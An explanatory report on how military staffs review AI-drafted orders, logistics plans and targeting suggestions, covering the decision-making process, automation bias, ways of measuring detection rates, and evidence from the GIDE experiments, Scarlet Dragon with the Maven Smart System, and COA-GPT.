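# How people review AI-generated military staff work: evidence from exercises and trials

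## What staff work is and how review can be measured

Military staff work is the documents and analysis that a headquarters produces so that a commander can decide and units can act. It includes orders, which are the best-known part, as well as logistics plans, intelligence summaries, briefing slides and timetables for coordinating units' movements. Armed forces, above all the American ones, now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write first drafts of much of this work. They say that a person reviews every draft, which means reading it before anyone uses it and accepting, correcting or rejecting it. Measuring how well review works requires knowing how many errors the drafts contain and what share of them people find.

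### From a division's order to a brigade's

A brigade has a few thousand soldiers and takes its orders from a division, which commands several brigades. Suppose a division has to get relief supplies to a town beyond a river. Its order covers every brigade and has annexes on intelligence, artillery, supply and other subjects. In one line of that order, the division directs 1st Brigade to secure Route South Dakota. Before the brigade can give orders to its own units, its staff has to work out what securing the road involves for this brigade, on this ground, by the deadline.

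A task that the division's order names, such as securing the road, is a specified task. A task that the order leaves out but that the brigade must do anyway is an implied task: if the road crosses the river, someone has to hold the bridge. From both lists the staff picks the essential tasks, those without which the mission fails, and writes them into the brigade's own mission statement. The road comes from a sample in an Army handbook, the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015). In the finished statement there, 1st Brigade secures Route South Dakota, in an area called Jackrabbit, by 0400 on 22 August 2009 so that humanitarian supplies can move. (The town, the river and the bridge are additions for illustration.)

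In its operations order, the brigade then turns that one sentence into instructions for its battalions: who holds the bridge, who patrols the road, when each unit moves, and where each unit's responsibility ends. Each battalion staff works from the brigade's order as the brigade worked from the division's, so if the brigade names the wrong bridge, the error carries into several other orders.

By the Army's rule of thumb, a headquarters uses one third of the time available before an operation and leaves two thirds to the units below it. In undated U.S. Army lesson notes, students apply the rule to a unit that gets its order at 0600 and must be ready to defend at 1800. The staff may use four of the twelve hours, so the company commanders must have their order by 1000. With 48 hours before an attack, the staff has sixteen. The staff's third has to cover both the thinking and any checking of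 drafts.

### The seven steps, and where a draft can enter

U.S. Army staffs use the military decision-making process to turn an order from higher headquarters into an order for their own unit. The 1997 field manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists seven steps, and the process still has seven.

1. Receipt of mission: the staff takes in the higher order, divides up the time and sends a first warning order to the units below; an AI tool can extract tasks and deadlines from the order and draft the warning.
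2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the unit must do, with what means, against which enemy and within what limits; a tool can draft the task lists, the estimates and the mission statement.
3. Course of action development: planners devise several candidate plans, called courses of action, for accomplishing the mission; a tool can propose some of them.
4. Course of action analysis: the staff wargames each candidate against what the enemy might do; a tool can suggest enemy reactions or write up the results.
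5. Course of action comparison: the staff weighs the candidates against criteria that it set earlier; a tool can fill in the comparison.
6. Course of action approval: the commander chooses; a tool can draft the briefing on which the commander relies.
7. Orders production: the staff turns the chosen plan into an operations order; a tool can write paragraphs, timelines and annexes.

Staffs use AI at different steps of the process. Three captains who served on a brigade staff at Fort Polk, Louisiana, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that they used AI for the first two steps and for writing the order, but that their planners built the courses of action by hand. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students at the Marine Corps staff college used a language model mostly during mission analysis. By contrast, the experimental system COA-GPT generates courses of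 action. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses it and warns against relying too heavily on what such systems produce.

The entry point matters because it determines what the reviewer can check against. An officer reviewing a machine's list of specified tasks can compare it with the division's order. A course of action has no source text that contains the right answer, so the reviewer has to judge whether the plan would work, which takes longer and leaves more room for competent officers to disagree. Timing also matters. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warned that errors made early in the process grow more troublesome as planning continues, and this applies to machine errors as much as to human ones. If the list of tasks omits the bridge and nobody notices, every course of action will omit it too, and reviewers of the later products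 may find them consistent.

Human staff work is a flawed baseline, though. The same handbook reported that trainers had observed a significant loss of units' ability to plan in detail over the preceding decade. Eight years later, in *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) introduced a newer edition meant to reverse negative trends that observers kept seeing in exercises. A machine draft with errors is therefore not necessarily worse than what a tired staff would have written.

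### Errors in the draft and habits in the reader

Most of the drafting tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text by predicting it from patterns in its training data and from the material it is given. This process does not guarantee that the text is true, and an LLM can produce hallucinations, which are fluent output that is false or refers to something that does not exist. The captains at Fort Polk found names of control measures (the lines and points on a map by which units coordinate) that looked and sounded right but did not appear in the original order.

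A draft can also be wrong because it leaves something out, and omissions are harder to spot because there is no sentence to question. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes AI agents at the Army's staff college whose briefing lacked risk assessments. Weist and Kepley traced the omission to gaps in the agents' instructions, which a separate LLM had generated. To find such an error, the reviewer needs an independent idea of what the product should contain.

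Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgment. It can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into crucial and even obvious errors, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argued in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, using cases involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. The findings collected in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* are mixed on whether experience protects people from it. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, but in a 1998 study of pilots, the experienced ones were more prone to omission errors, meaning that they missed problems the automation had not pointed out. Training and procedure help, but mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress, according to a short companion summary, also titled *AI Safety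 and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A brigade staff near the end of a planning cycle is normally under stress.

Anchoring is a different problem, in which a first proposal tends to limit the alternatives that people then consider. It can happen even when the draft has no errors. Suppose a tool proposes three sound ways to secure Route South Dakota, all by road, and the planners spend their time improving them. If a helicopter landing beyond the river would have been better, the staff has missed a better option, but a reviewer who checked every line of the three plans would find nothing to correct.

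### Four quantities

Reports on AI drafting often run together four things that need separate counts. One is the number of errors in the draft before anyone reviews it. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. Released errors are the ones still in the product after review, and they are what the units below receive. The acceptance rate is the share of the machine's output that reviewers keep, with or without edits. Three of the four fit into one relation:

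$$\text{released errors} = \text{draft errors} \times (1 - \text{detection rate}) + \text{errors the reviewer adds}$$

The last term accounts for errors that reviewers introduce, for instance when they "correct" a grid reference that was right. The relation assumes that whoever finds an error also removes it, and a wrong repair counts as an added error.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Two drafts have 100 statements each. In both, the reviewer strikes out every error they find, keeps everything else and adds no mistakes.

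| Invented example | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 20 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Errors found and struck out | 16 | 1 |
| Released errors | 4 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 84% | 99% |

If a reviewer at one headquarters catches 16 of the 20 errors in its draft orders, and a reviewer at another catches one of five, both sets of orders go out with four errors. A commander who saw only the finished orders would rate the two headquarters alike. A good final product therefore does not show that review was good, since the draft may have been good already. If the reviewers swapped drafts and caught errors at the same rates, the second would miss 16 errors and the first would miss one.

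The acceptance rate is, if anything, misleading here because the weaker reviewer has the higher rate. A 99% rate could result from careful review of an excellent draft or from a mediocre draft that nobody read. The rate also includes output that people kept after editing, so a staff that rewrites half the sentences in a plan may still report that it accepted the whole plan.

A list of the errors a staff caught doesn't give its detection rate either, unless we also know how many errors the draft contained. A staff that caught sixteen errors found 80% of them if the draft contained twenty, but only 20% if it contained eighty, in which case 64 went out with the order.

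This way of counting errors gives a misspelt name the same weight as a reversed boundary between two units, though only the reversed boundary is likely to get soldiers shot at by their own side. A useful count would sort errors by consequence. The count also misses anchoring, in which reviewers stay close to the draft's plan and don't think of a better one, because overlooking a better plan isn't an error in the draft.

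### What each kind of evidence can establish

Five kinds of evidence about review are available, and they differ in how many of these quantities they can determine. They are listed below from weakest to strongest, but the ranking applies only to evidence about the quality of review. Someone who was present is a better source than any test on where in the process a staff used its tool.

An official statement can establish that an exercise took place, which tool the service used and what the service claims about the tool. An officer's statement in a press release that humans review all output is evidence of a policy. It doesn't provide any of the four quantities unless the service also explains who did the counting and what they counted.

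A participant's account shows what kinds of error occurred and that somebody noticed them. The captains' list from Fort Polk is one such account, and it is specific enough to be valuable. But people cannot report the errors they missed. To partly offset the weakness of memory, Chapa and Cantu combined students' survey answers with usage data from the tool's vendor. Usage data can confirm when people consulted a model, but not whether they checked its answers.

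Instructors are not part of the staff that did the work and often know what the exercise should have produced, so they can record errors that the staff released. But an instructor usually knows which team had the AI and may be hoping for a particular result. The instructor's scale can also be a poor measure of quality. Weist, an instructor, and Kepley, a student, compared a human staff of 14 with a two-person team using AI agents. They scored the agents' briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on visuals, with 100% meaning an exact match. On such a scale, the agents would lose points for finding an implied task that the human staff had overlooked.

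In a blinded comparison, the judges don't know which product came from a machine, so their expectations about AI can't bias the scores. Calculating a detection rate requires judging both the raw drafts, to measure the errors present before review, and the finished products, to measure the errors that remain afterwards. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, offers a civilian example of a blinded check on raw output. LLMs screened the literature, and an engineer who could not see the model's decisions rescreened a sample of 322 titles and abstracts, judging 53 of them relevant. The model had rejected two of those 53, a miss rate of 3.8%. That figure rests on two records and measures the machine's draft against one person's judgment. It doesn't show how often the human authors would have caught such a miss.

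The strongest evidence comes from tests in which the experimenter plants errors and so knows how many there are to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts and measured how often reviewers noticed them. One such error changed a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25 to 2.5 times while the results section kept the original value. The reviewers were language models, so the results don't show how often officers would catch errors in an operations order.

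## The Global Information Dominance Experiments and the blinded logistics test

In March 2024 the Pentagon gave some of its logistics officers an AI tool and left others without one. Assessors judged both groups' work, reportedly without knowing which group had produced it. The test was part of the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), a series in which American headquarters try out software for sharing data and making decisions. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, described the test on a public panel about a week later. He explained the set-up but gave no scores, so the test is more useful as an example of how to study AI-assisted staff work than as evidence of how well anyone did it.

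### A series built to field software

GIDE started in 2020 at U.S. Northern Command, one of the eleven combatant commands that run American military operations in a region of the world or in a field such as transport. In 2023 the Pentagon's data and AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), relaunched the series with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, beginning with the fifth round. The experiments are meant to connect the data of the services and their allies so that commanders work from the same information and decide faster. According to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog, the events use operational networks with live data.

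In CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of the panel, Strohmeyer contrasted GIDE, which runs about every 90 days, with ordinary exercises, which take place every 12 to 18 months. Software engineers sit next to the officers who use their programs and hear immediately what fails. An engineer can learn what to change by watching an officer struggle with a screen, without a sample size or a scoring sheet, but outsiders need both to judge whether the tool improved the plans.

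Generative AI entered the series with GIDE 6, which was scheduled for 5 June to 26 July 2023, according to CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023). Margie Palmieri, then the office's deputy chief, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon testing generative AI in ‘global information dominance’ experiments* that it was testing about five models. She wanted to learn whether the office could train them on military data, how users interacted with them, and what to measure, since good evaluation metrics for generative AI did not yet exist. She called hallucination a huge problem for the department. She did not name the models or say how well they were performing.

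OODA Loop, relaying a Bloomberg interview from the same summer, reported that a language model had answered a request for information in ten minutes, a job that often takes days and several people. Strohmeyer called the test highly successful but said the technology was not "ready for primetime". It is unclear whether the test was part of GIDE 6, or whether the ten minutes included anyone checking the answer. If checking took another hour, the process would still have been far faster than the old one, but the ten-minute figure would leave out most of the time taken.

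### The test in GIDE 9

GIDE 9 ended about a week before the panel and overlapped with Project Convergence, a large Army-led exercise. For the test, CDAO chose a routine task for a J-4, the logistics chief of a joint headquarters. Participants from several combatant commands had to work out how to get supplies or support from one location to another, weigh the means of transport, and recommend a solution. Strohmeyer said they had very little time but did not say how much. One team could use a generative AI tool that showed its sources, while the other worked without it.

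The job is tedious and full of facts that change. Breaking Defense listed some of the questions planners must answer: what the forward units need, who has it now, which ports and bridges can take the load, and whether those are still intact. Strohmeyer stressed that the participants do such work for a living and were not a research organisation. This is a strength, because most experiments on how people check AI output use students or paid volunteers, who know less about what a bad logistics plan looks like.

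Strohmeyer called the test "single blind" without saying who was blind to what. Breaking Defense reported that the assessors did not know which team had used the AI. This is plausible, because the participants would probably have noticed whether they had the tool, but it rests on one sentence in a news report. Later that year, GovConWire (2024) reported that Strohmeyer had described a "double blind" test at a recent GIDE, in which generative AI accurately summarised a logistics situation. He may have been describing the same test more loosely, or he may have meant a different one, since summarising a situation is easier than recommending what to do about it.

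### What the blinding could and could not do

Blinding keeps the assessors' opinions of AI out of their scores, which matters because the organisers of the series want to field the software. But it fails if the assessors can tell which product was made with AI. They could have guessed from typical machine phrasing, or from the tool's source references if the officers left them in their recommendation. Organisers can reduce this risk by putting both products into one format, or test for it by asking the assessors afterwards to guess which was which and checking whether they beat chance. None of the public accounts mentions either step. Blinding also does not correct for differences between the teams. If there were only two, the one with the better logistics officer may have done better for that reason alone. Strohmeyer did not say how many people took part or how the organisers divided them.

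If all of this went well and the assessors preferred the plans from the team with the tool, a commander would have learned that staff with this tool do better work than staff without it under the same deadline. The commander would still not know how the officers checked the tool's drafts, because the assessors saw only finished recommendations. The officers may even have written the plan themselves and used the tool only to look up port capacities, leaving no draft to review. To judge the checking, the assessors would also have needed to score the tool's raw output, and Strohmeyer did not mention anyone saving it.

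### The verdict, and how it grew

On the panel, the moderator, Gregory Allen, asked for the test's results and how helpful the language model had been. Strohmeyer replied that for certain uses it was "proving to have a lot of value", and that it was neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box. He then talked about uses across GIDE's workflows in general, such as searching open sources for changes to an area's road network and writing the first draft of the information a commander needs about a developing situation. He did not say which team had produced the better logistics plans.

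Strohmeyer's answer is therefore a director's impression of several rounds of experiments, and it is unknown how much the comparison influenced it. Press reports made stronger claims. Breaking Defense reported that the supply officers themselves thought the technology showed "huge potential", although the praise it quoted came from Strohmeyer. MeriTalk reported that language models could save "hundreds and hundreds of hours", but in the transcript that phrase describes how long commands spend preparing information for a commander. Strohmeyer did not say how much of that time the AI had saved.

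The transcript and the reports by Breaking Defense, MeriTalk and GovConWire don't include scores, sample sizes or error counts from the test, and GAO's discussion of the series a year later doesn't mention the test. CDAO may have published these figures elsewhere. When Strohmeyer spoke, his team was still working through the feedback from GIDE 9 to prepare for GIDE 10, so he may not have had the numbers yet.

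Breaking Defense quoted him as calling the output "initial content creation, not the final answer". In his view, a human should curate and edit the draft, and the tool should display the sources it used so that the human can check them.

This display helps with some errors more than others. Suppose the brigade that has to secure Route South Dakota needs bridging equipment, and the tool recommends bringing it through a certain port, citing a report on the port's cranes. An officer can check whether the report exists and gives the capacity that the tool claims. That check catches hallucinations and misreadings, but it won't reveal that a crane has broken down since the report was written, or that a railway would have been quicker. In Strohmeyer's example of the road network, sources let an officer confirm each change the tool reports, but they don't show the changes it missed.

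The display also works only if people check the sources, and the participants were short of time. Opening five reports to verify five facts could have used up much of the time the tool had saved. A log of which sources they opened would have been a simple but imperfect measure of review, since people can open a document without reading it. CDAO may have kept such a log, but nobody has mentioned one publicly.

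### The rule that a human is always accountable

Strohmeyer said that his team took its cues from Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 and gave 18 months to work out how the department should use generative AI. Within its first 30 days the task force issued interim guidance, half of which was that existing policies still applied. Its commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, summed up the other half on the same panel as "a human is always accountable". Whoever uses the tool is the author of the result and cannot say that Google or OpenAI wrote it. A commander who bases a decision on the output answers for that decision. Lugo added that the guidance told people to experiment, but to query the output, be sceptical of it and keep a human in the loop.

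The rule settles in advance who is accountable for a mistake, and it gives officers a reason to read what they sign, though it applies even if they sign without reading. It gives little guidance on how to review a draft, since it doesn't specify how long to spend, which facts to trace to a source, or whether a second person should look at it. Being accountable also doesn't make an officer able to find errors. An officer with ten minutes and no other information is fully accountable for a plan based on a wrong port report, but has almost no chance of catching the mistake.

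### Licences without repairs

Even good review has a limited effect if nobody fixes the faults it finds. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes an example from the U.S. Army War College, where GIDE paid for licences to Donovan, a planning assistant made by Scale AI. The college's wargamers used Donovan in May 2025 and found several faults, including that it produced movement times without calculating them. The GIDE arrangement did not allow the government to fund further development to fix these faults, and Donovan's performance did not improve.

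This seems to conflict with Strohmeyer's picture of engineers who hear complaints at the next desk, but both accounts can be true. An engineer can probably move a button or connect a new data feed between experiments, whereas giving a language model a reliable way to calculate march tables is a development project that needs funding.

Review corrects errors in one draft, but the next draft will have as many unless someone changes the tool or the way people use it. If nobody fixes the fault in Donovan's movement tables, every staff that asks for one has to discover it again. Allen said on the panel that most service members change jobs every two years, so an officer who has learned to distrust the tables will soon be in another post. A standing instruction not to use the tool for movement times would be a simple remedy, as long as it reached all the users.

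Wilcox and Pfaff describe one product and one wargame, and Wilcox co-wrote the college's own paper on that game. Scale AI might tell the story differently. But they also report that vendors at a CDAO conference in September 2025 complained of how hard it was to get valid feedback from operational users. If so, the users found faults that no one would pay to fix, while companies that might have wanted to fix them didn't hear enough. The War College was looking into other sources of money, including cooperative research agreements and a programme for small businesses. (A note under the article discloses that Google's Gemini wrote its abstract, with light editing from one of the two men. That is more than any public account of GIDE discloses about who drafted a product and who checked it.)

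### The series in 2025 and 2026

Officials told GAO that twelve GIDE events had taken place by April 2025. One result is relevant to reviewing AI-generated staff work, although it did not come from a language model. Planners at U.S. Central Command used to collect information separately from operational and logistics planners, then combine it in documents and slides to see whether a course of action was feasible. CDAO joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see logistics problems with a proposed course of action and adjust it. This display gives reviewers independent information to check a plan against, unlike footnotes chosen by the drafting tool. GAO reported the commands' favourable descriptions but no error rates from before or after the change.

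GIDE 13 took place in April 2025, again alongside Project Convergence. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) describes an internal document in which CDAO officials listed the integration of several outside companies' generative AI tools among their successes. They wrote that this "significantly accelerates" the processing of complex information in manoeuvre, intelligence, fires and logistics. A defense official did not answer questions about who made the tools or what staffs used them for, but said that the combatant commands also had them outside the experiments, so operators could keep refining how they used them between experiments. Staffs may therefore have learned much of what they know about checking drafts during ordinary work, without assessors present.

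CDAO also began a series of smaller events called GIDE X in 2025. Republic World's *New Pentagon Experiment Series Targets the US Military's Biggest Weakness* (2025) describes them as work on data feeds and system integration and does not mention staff products. That July, Strohmeyer and Benjamin Jensen published a report for CSIS, a Washington research institute, on how AI should change military staffs. The report, in a copy hosted by The Republic of Agora (2025), recommends that CDAO build on GIDE with repeated wargames that test competing staff designs against the same threat scenarios. These wargames would extend GIDE 9's side-by-side comparison from a single tool to whole headquarters.

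The official who spoke about GIDE 13 also confirmed plans for GIDE 14, but public accounts of the numbered experiments seem to stop there, with none found for 2026. By then CDAO was presenting its work under other names. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) lists the Agent Network project, which is meant to put AI agents into command-and-control systems such as the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for targeting and shared operational data. CDAO's chief, Cameron Stanley, did not mention GIDE in his written testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026.

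In that testimony, *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) reported that synchronising targeting in Central Command's area now took hours instead of weeks, but he gave no figure for errors. He also mentioned the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool at U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, an AI system for supply decisions and their risks. It is probably the system most similar to the tool in the GIDE 9 test. He didn't say whether anyone had compared its output with that of officers working without it.

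Stanley reported that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had more than 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users. He did not say whether the training covered how to check a draft. The platform also had over 60,000 AI agents, some of which answered questions on the law of armed conflict. Stanley wrote that these agents were "replacing static manuals". If he meant that literally, officers will lose a text they could have used to check the agents' answers.

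## Scarlet Dragon and Project Convergence

CDAO also paid for rounds of Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps practises finding and striking targets with the help of AI. Reviewers there mostly check images. An algorithm marks an object as a possible target, and a soldier decides whether it is one. In Project Convergence, a larger Army series, researchers have tested COA-GPT, which writes courses of action for planners to correct and approve. Public accounts of both series contain far more about speed than about how well people checked the AI's output.

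### From a satellite image to a strike

The corps is a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with four divisions under it. St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, traced the series to a table-top exercise in the headquarters basement in 2020. Late that year, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile unit struck it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Passing the target from the sensor to the shooter took 743 minutes. In August 2024 the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said it now took less than one minute (MeriTalk, 2024).

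The software behind this change is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to bring AI to military users. The system's main contractor is Palantir, a data company. The steps below combine descriptions from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Their order can vary.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
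|---|---|---|
| Collection | Puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map | Which algorithms to run on the data |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Selection | Shows friendly forces and civilians nearby | An officer dismisses the target, or accepts it as lawful and gives it a priority |
| Matching | Ranks the available weapons, for instance by time to strike, distance and fuel | An officer chooses one |
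| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses the strike |
| Assessment | Shows images from after the strike and stores the findings | An analyst judges the damage |

A person can therefore stop a target at three points: detection, selection and approval. But only the analyst is specifically assigned to compare the label with the image. The later officers can look at the image again, but if they rely on the analyst's confirmation, only the analyst has checked what the object is. All three steps will miss a tank that the algorithm failed to mark, unless the analyst also looks outside the boxes.

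It is unclear whether Cogbill's "under a minute" includes the time the analyst spends looking at the image. If it does, the review is very short, but if timing starts only after someone has approved the target, the figure doesn't include any review time.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known result of Scarlet Dragon is about staff numbers. Probasco, a researcher at CSET, wrote that the corps had used MSS to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq. That cell was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

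The comparison measures how many people each side needed for about the same performance. Probasco did not define performance, which could mean the number of targets handled in a day or the time from finding a target to striking it. She also gave no accuracy figure with the comparison and did not say how many of the machine's suggestions the 20 people rejected. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She left out details of the system because the military was using it in operations.

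The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work. "Benefitted from" could include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere, while the count of 20 excludes the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software. The Iraq cell also worked in a war, whereas the corps worked in exercises, with no enemy fire and presumably fewer targets.

Later versions dropped most of this uncertainty:

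- Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as the Iraq cell, which implies that somebody had counted the work.
- Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, said that the team could "match and even exceed" the earlier performance, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.
- Wilcox and Pfaff wrote as if the corps had used AI during Operation Iraqi Freedom itself, some 14 years before Project Maven began.
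- CSET, in a 2026 summary, had the 20-person team accomplishing what had "required" 2,000 people in 2003. Probasco had written only that the earlier cell had the benefit of that many.

The smaller staff may have lost no scrutiny if most of the 2,000 spent their time moving data around. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He was speaking loosely and not about the Iraq cell in particular. Taken literally, though, 3% of 2,000 people's time is equivalent to 60 full-time analysts. Even if the 20 did nothing but analysis, they would have a third of that capacity, and the software would have to make up the difference. The cut therefore probably removed some human judgment as well as clerical work, though that may be a good trade, since computers can do dull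 analysis such as counting vehicles in an image.

### Signs that people checked

Some of the operators must have been comparing detections with the images, because they noticed when algorithms performed worse. Probasco reported that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. The account doesn't include how many false detections they had accepted by then, and people are more likely to notice a sudden drop in accuracy than a steady error rate.

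Cogbill described the human in the loop as an override "if the AI starts to stray". That role requires less checking than confirming every label. A reviewer in it may notice when an algorithm starts labelling sheds as tanks, but could easily miss one wrong label among many correct ones.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in an early deployment in Somalia. It also quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer was probably not talking about the Somalia software, and the algorithms had improved a great deal since then. Accepting nearly every detection makes sense when an algorithm is very accurate, but if more than half of its detections are wrong, a reviewer who does so will approve more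 false targets than real ones.

The pace of decisions also limits the time for review. Army leaders hope that MSS will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people had to meet this goal alone, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, divided between the analyst, the officer who selects the target and everyone after them. Real operations have been slower. When the corps was passing possible targets to Ukraine in 2022, its record was 267 in a day, or about one every five minutes.

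CSIS concluded that MSS can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment, since people can validate the AI's labels in the interface. A validation step is weak evidence for that, because the benefit depends on what people do at that step. Air & Space Forces Magazine went further in an early report, writing that decision times had fallen from as much as five hours to one "while also improving accuracy". Even if that is right, better algorithms could have produced the improvement without help from the reviewers.

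Figures on the algorithms' accuracy very likely exist. The programme hired a company, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously, and Cogbill said that the corps had a new baseline to measure against every 90 days. The exercises would also be a good place to test the reviewers. Organisers know where they put the practice targets, so they could add decoys and count how many the analysts accept. (The inflatable tank of 2020 was the sort of object that armies use as a decoy, so a good reviewer would have rejected it in a war, although "tank" was the correct label in the exercise.) The corps may have run such tests, but the results Cogbill presented were about speed.

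### Why a plan is harder to check than a target

An analyst checking a detection can see the image. They usually answer yes, no or can't tell, and a second sensor can often settle any doubt. An error in one label doesn't affect the next, so errors are fairly easy to count.

Reviewers have no image to check a course of action against, and its parts depend on one another. Suppose a tool proposes that 1st Brigade secure Route South Dakota by sending one battalion to the bridge while another clears the road. If the reviewer changes the first battalion's task, the timings for the second may also be wrong. Planners also rarely reject a whole course of action. They keep the parts they like, so it is hard to count the errors they found.

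A low error rate among Scarlet Dragon's analysts would show that trained people can confirm visual labels quickly. Checking machine-written orders is a different skill, so the error rate would be poor evidence of how well officers do it.

Both kinds of output now appear in the same software. According to CSIS, MSS has language-model tools that answer questions about documents and support AI assistants. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, and can look for patterns in thousands of detections. Checking such a pattern would mean going back through at least some of the detections, and an analyst used to clicking through labels may not notice that this takes more work.

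### The exercises of 2025 and 2026

Recent rounds of Scarlet Dragon have mostly tested connections and sensors. In August 2025, engineers linked a battle simulator to an unclassified version of MSS, and PEO STRI (2025), the Army office for simulation and training, called the test a success because the data flowed. In December the corps sent targeting data through MSS to a rocket launcher that soldiers were loading onto aircraft, and combined radar and other tracks of helicopters and drones into one air picture. St Clair quoted a corps imagery technician, Sean Benson, who liked that Scarlet Dragon was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". This freedom suits people who want to try out ideas, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will count errors the same way from one exercise to the next.

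Breaking Defense's spring 2026 report on the series describes a task closer to staff work. The corps wanted a dashboard to predict supply needs, but logistics reports can be 18 to 24 hours old and inaccurate by the time they reach corps headquarters. A reviewer there couldn't find the error by comparing the dashboard with those reports, because both use the same data, and would have to call the unit. The corps was considering a better remedy, which was to let companies send data directly to MSS from secure devices. CSET's 2026 summary found a similar obstacle in ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, where much of the data that AI tools would need sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

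The latest round ran from 8 to 17 September 2026 and focused on detecting drones, including swarms (Defense Daily, *Scarlet Dragon 26.3*). The month before, testers flew small drones low and fast over a range in Fayetteville to see which sensors could track them (U.S. Army, *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*, 2026). The testers knew when a drone was in the air, so they could count misses and false alarms. But such a test doesn't measure how soldiers decide whether to believe the sensors.

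### How COA-GPT writes a plan

Project Convergence is the Army's main series of large experiments with the other services and allies. COA-GPT joined its sixth "capstone" event in July 2026, but the system goes back to a paper that two researchers at the Army Research Laboratory published more than two years earlier. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, described a process with five steps:

1. The planner enters the objective, the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. An image of the map is optional.
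2. The software adds standing instructions and a few lines of doctrine, such as the names of the forms of manoeuvre.
3. The language model, then a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, returns one or more plans. Each has a name, a short overview and one command for every friendly unit, for example to attack towards a point on the map.
4. The software draws the plan on a map. The planner types corrections in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan.
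5. Once the commander approves the plan, the software simulates it several times and reports the score and the losses.

The order of the last two steps matters for review. In the Army's normal process, the staff wargames each candidate before the commander chooses. Here the commander approves first and sees the simulated losses afterwards. The commander can still change their mind, but they see the best evidence against the plan only after they have committed to it.

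Goecks and Waytowich also instructed the model to explain in each overview why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinct from the others. A staff is supposed to test a course of action against these same criteria. A planner in a hurry could mistake a fluent paragraph on feasibility for the result of a check, even though the same model wrote both the plan and the paragraph.

The sample plan in the paper's appendix, whose format the model was meant to copy, contains an error of the kind reviewers have to catch. In the entry for an aviation unit, a command has the ID number of the infantry unit listed above it. The error may have done no harm in a template, but in a real order it would send the wrong unit. A reviewer checking whether the plan made tactical sense could easily miss a wrong ten-digit number.

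### What the 2024 test measured

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's standard AI controlled the enemy, which mostly defended fixed positions at three crossings. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed.

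For each version of the system, the model wrote five plans and the game ran each one ten times. That makes 50 runs, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the evidence is closer to five data points than to 50.

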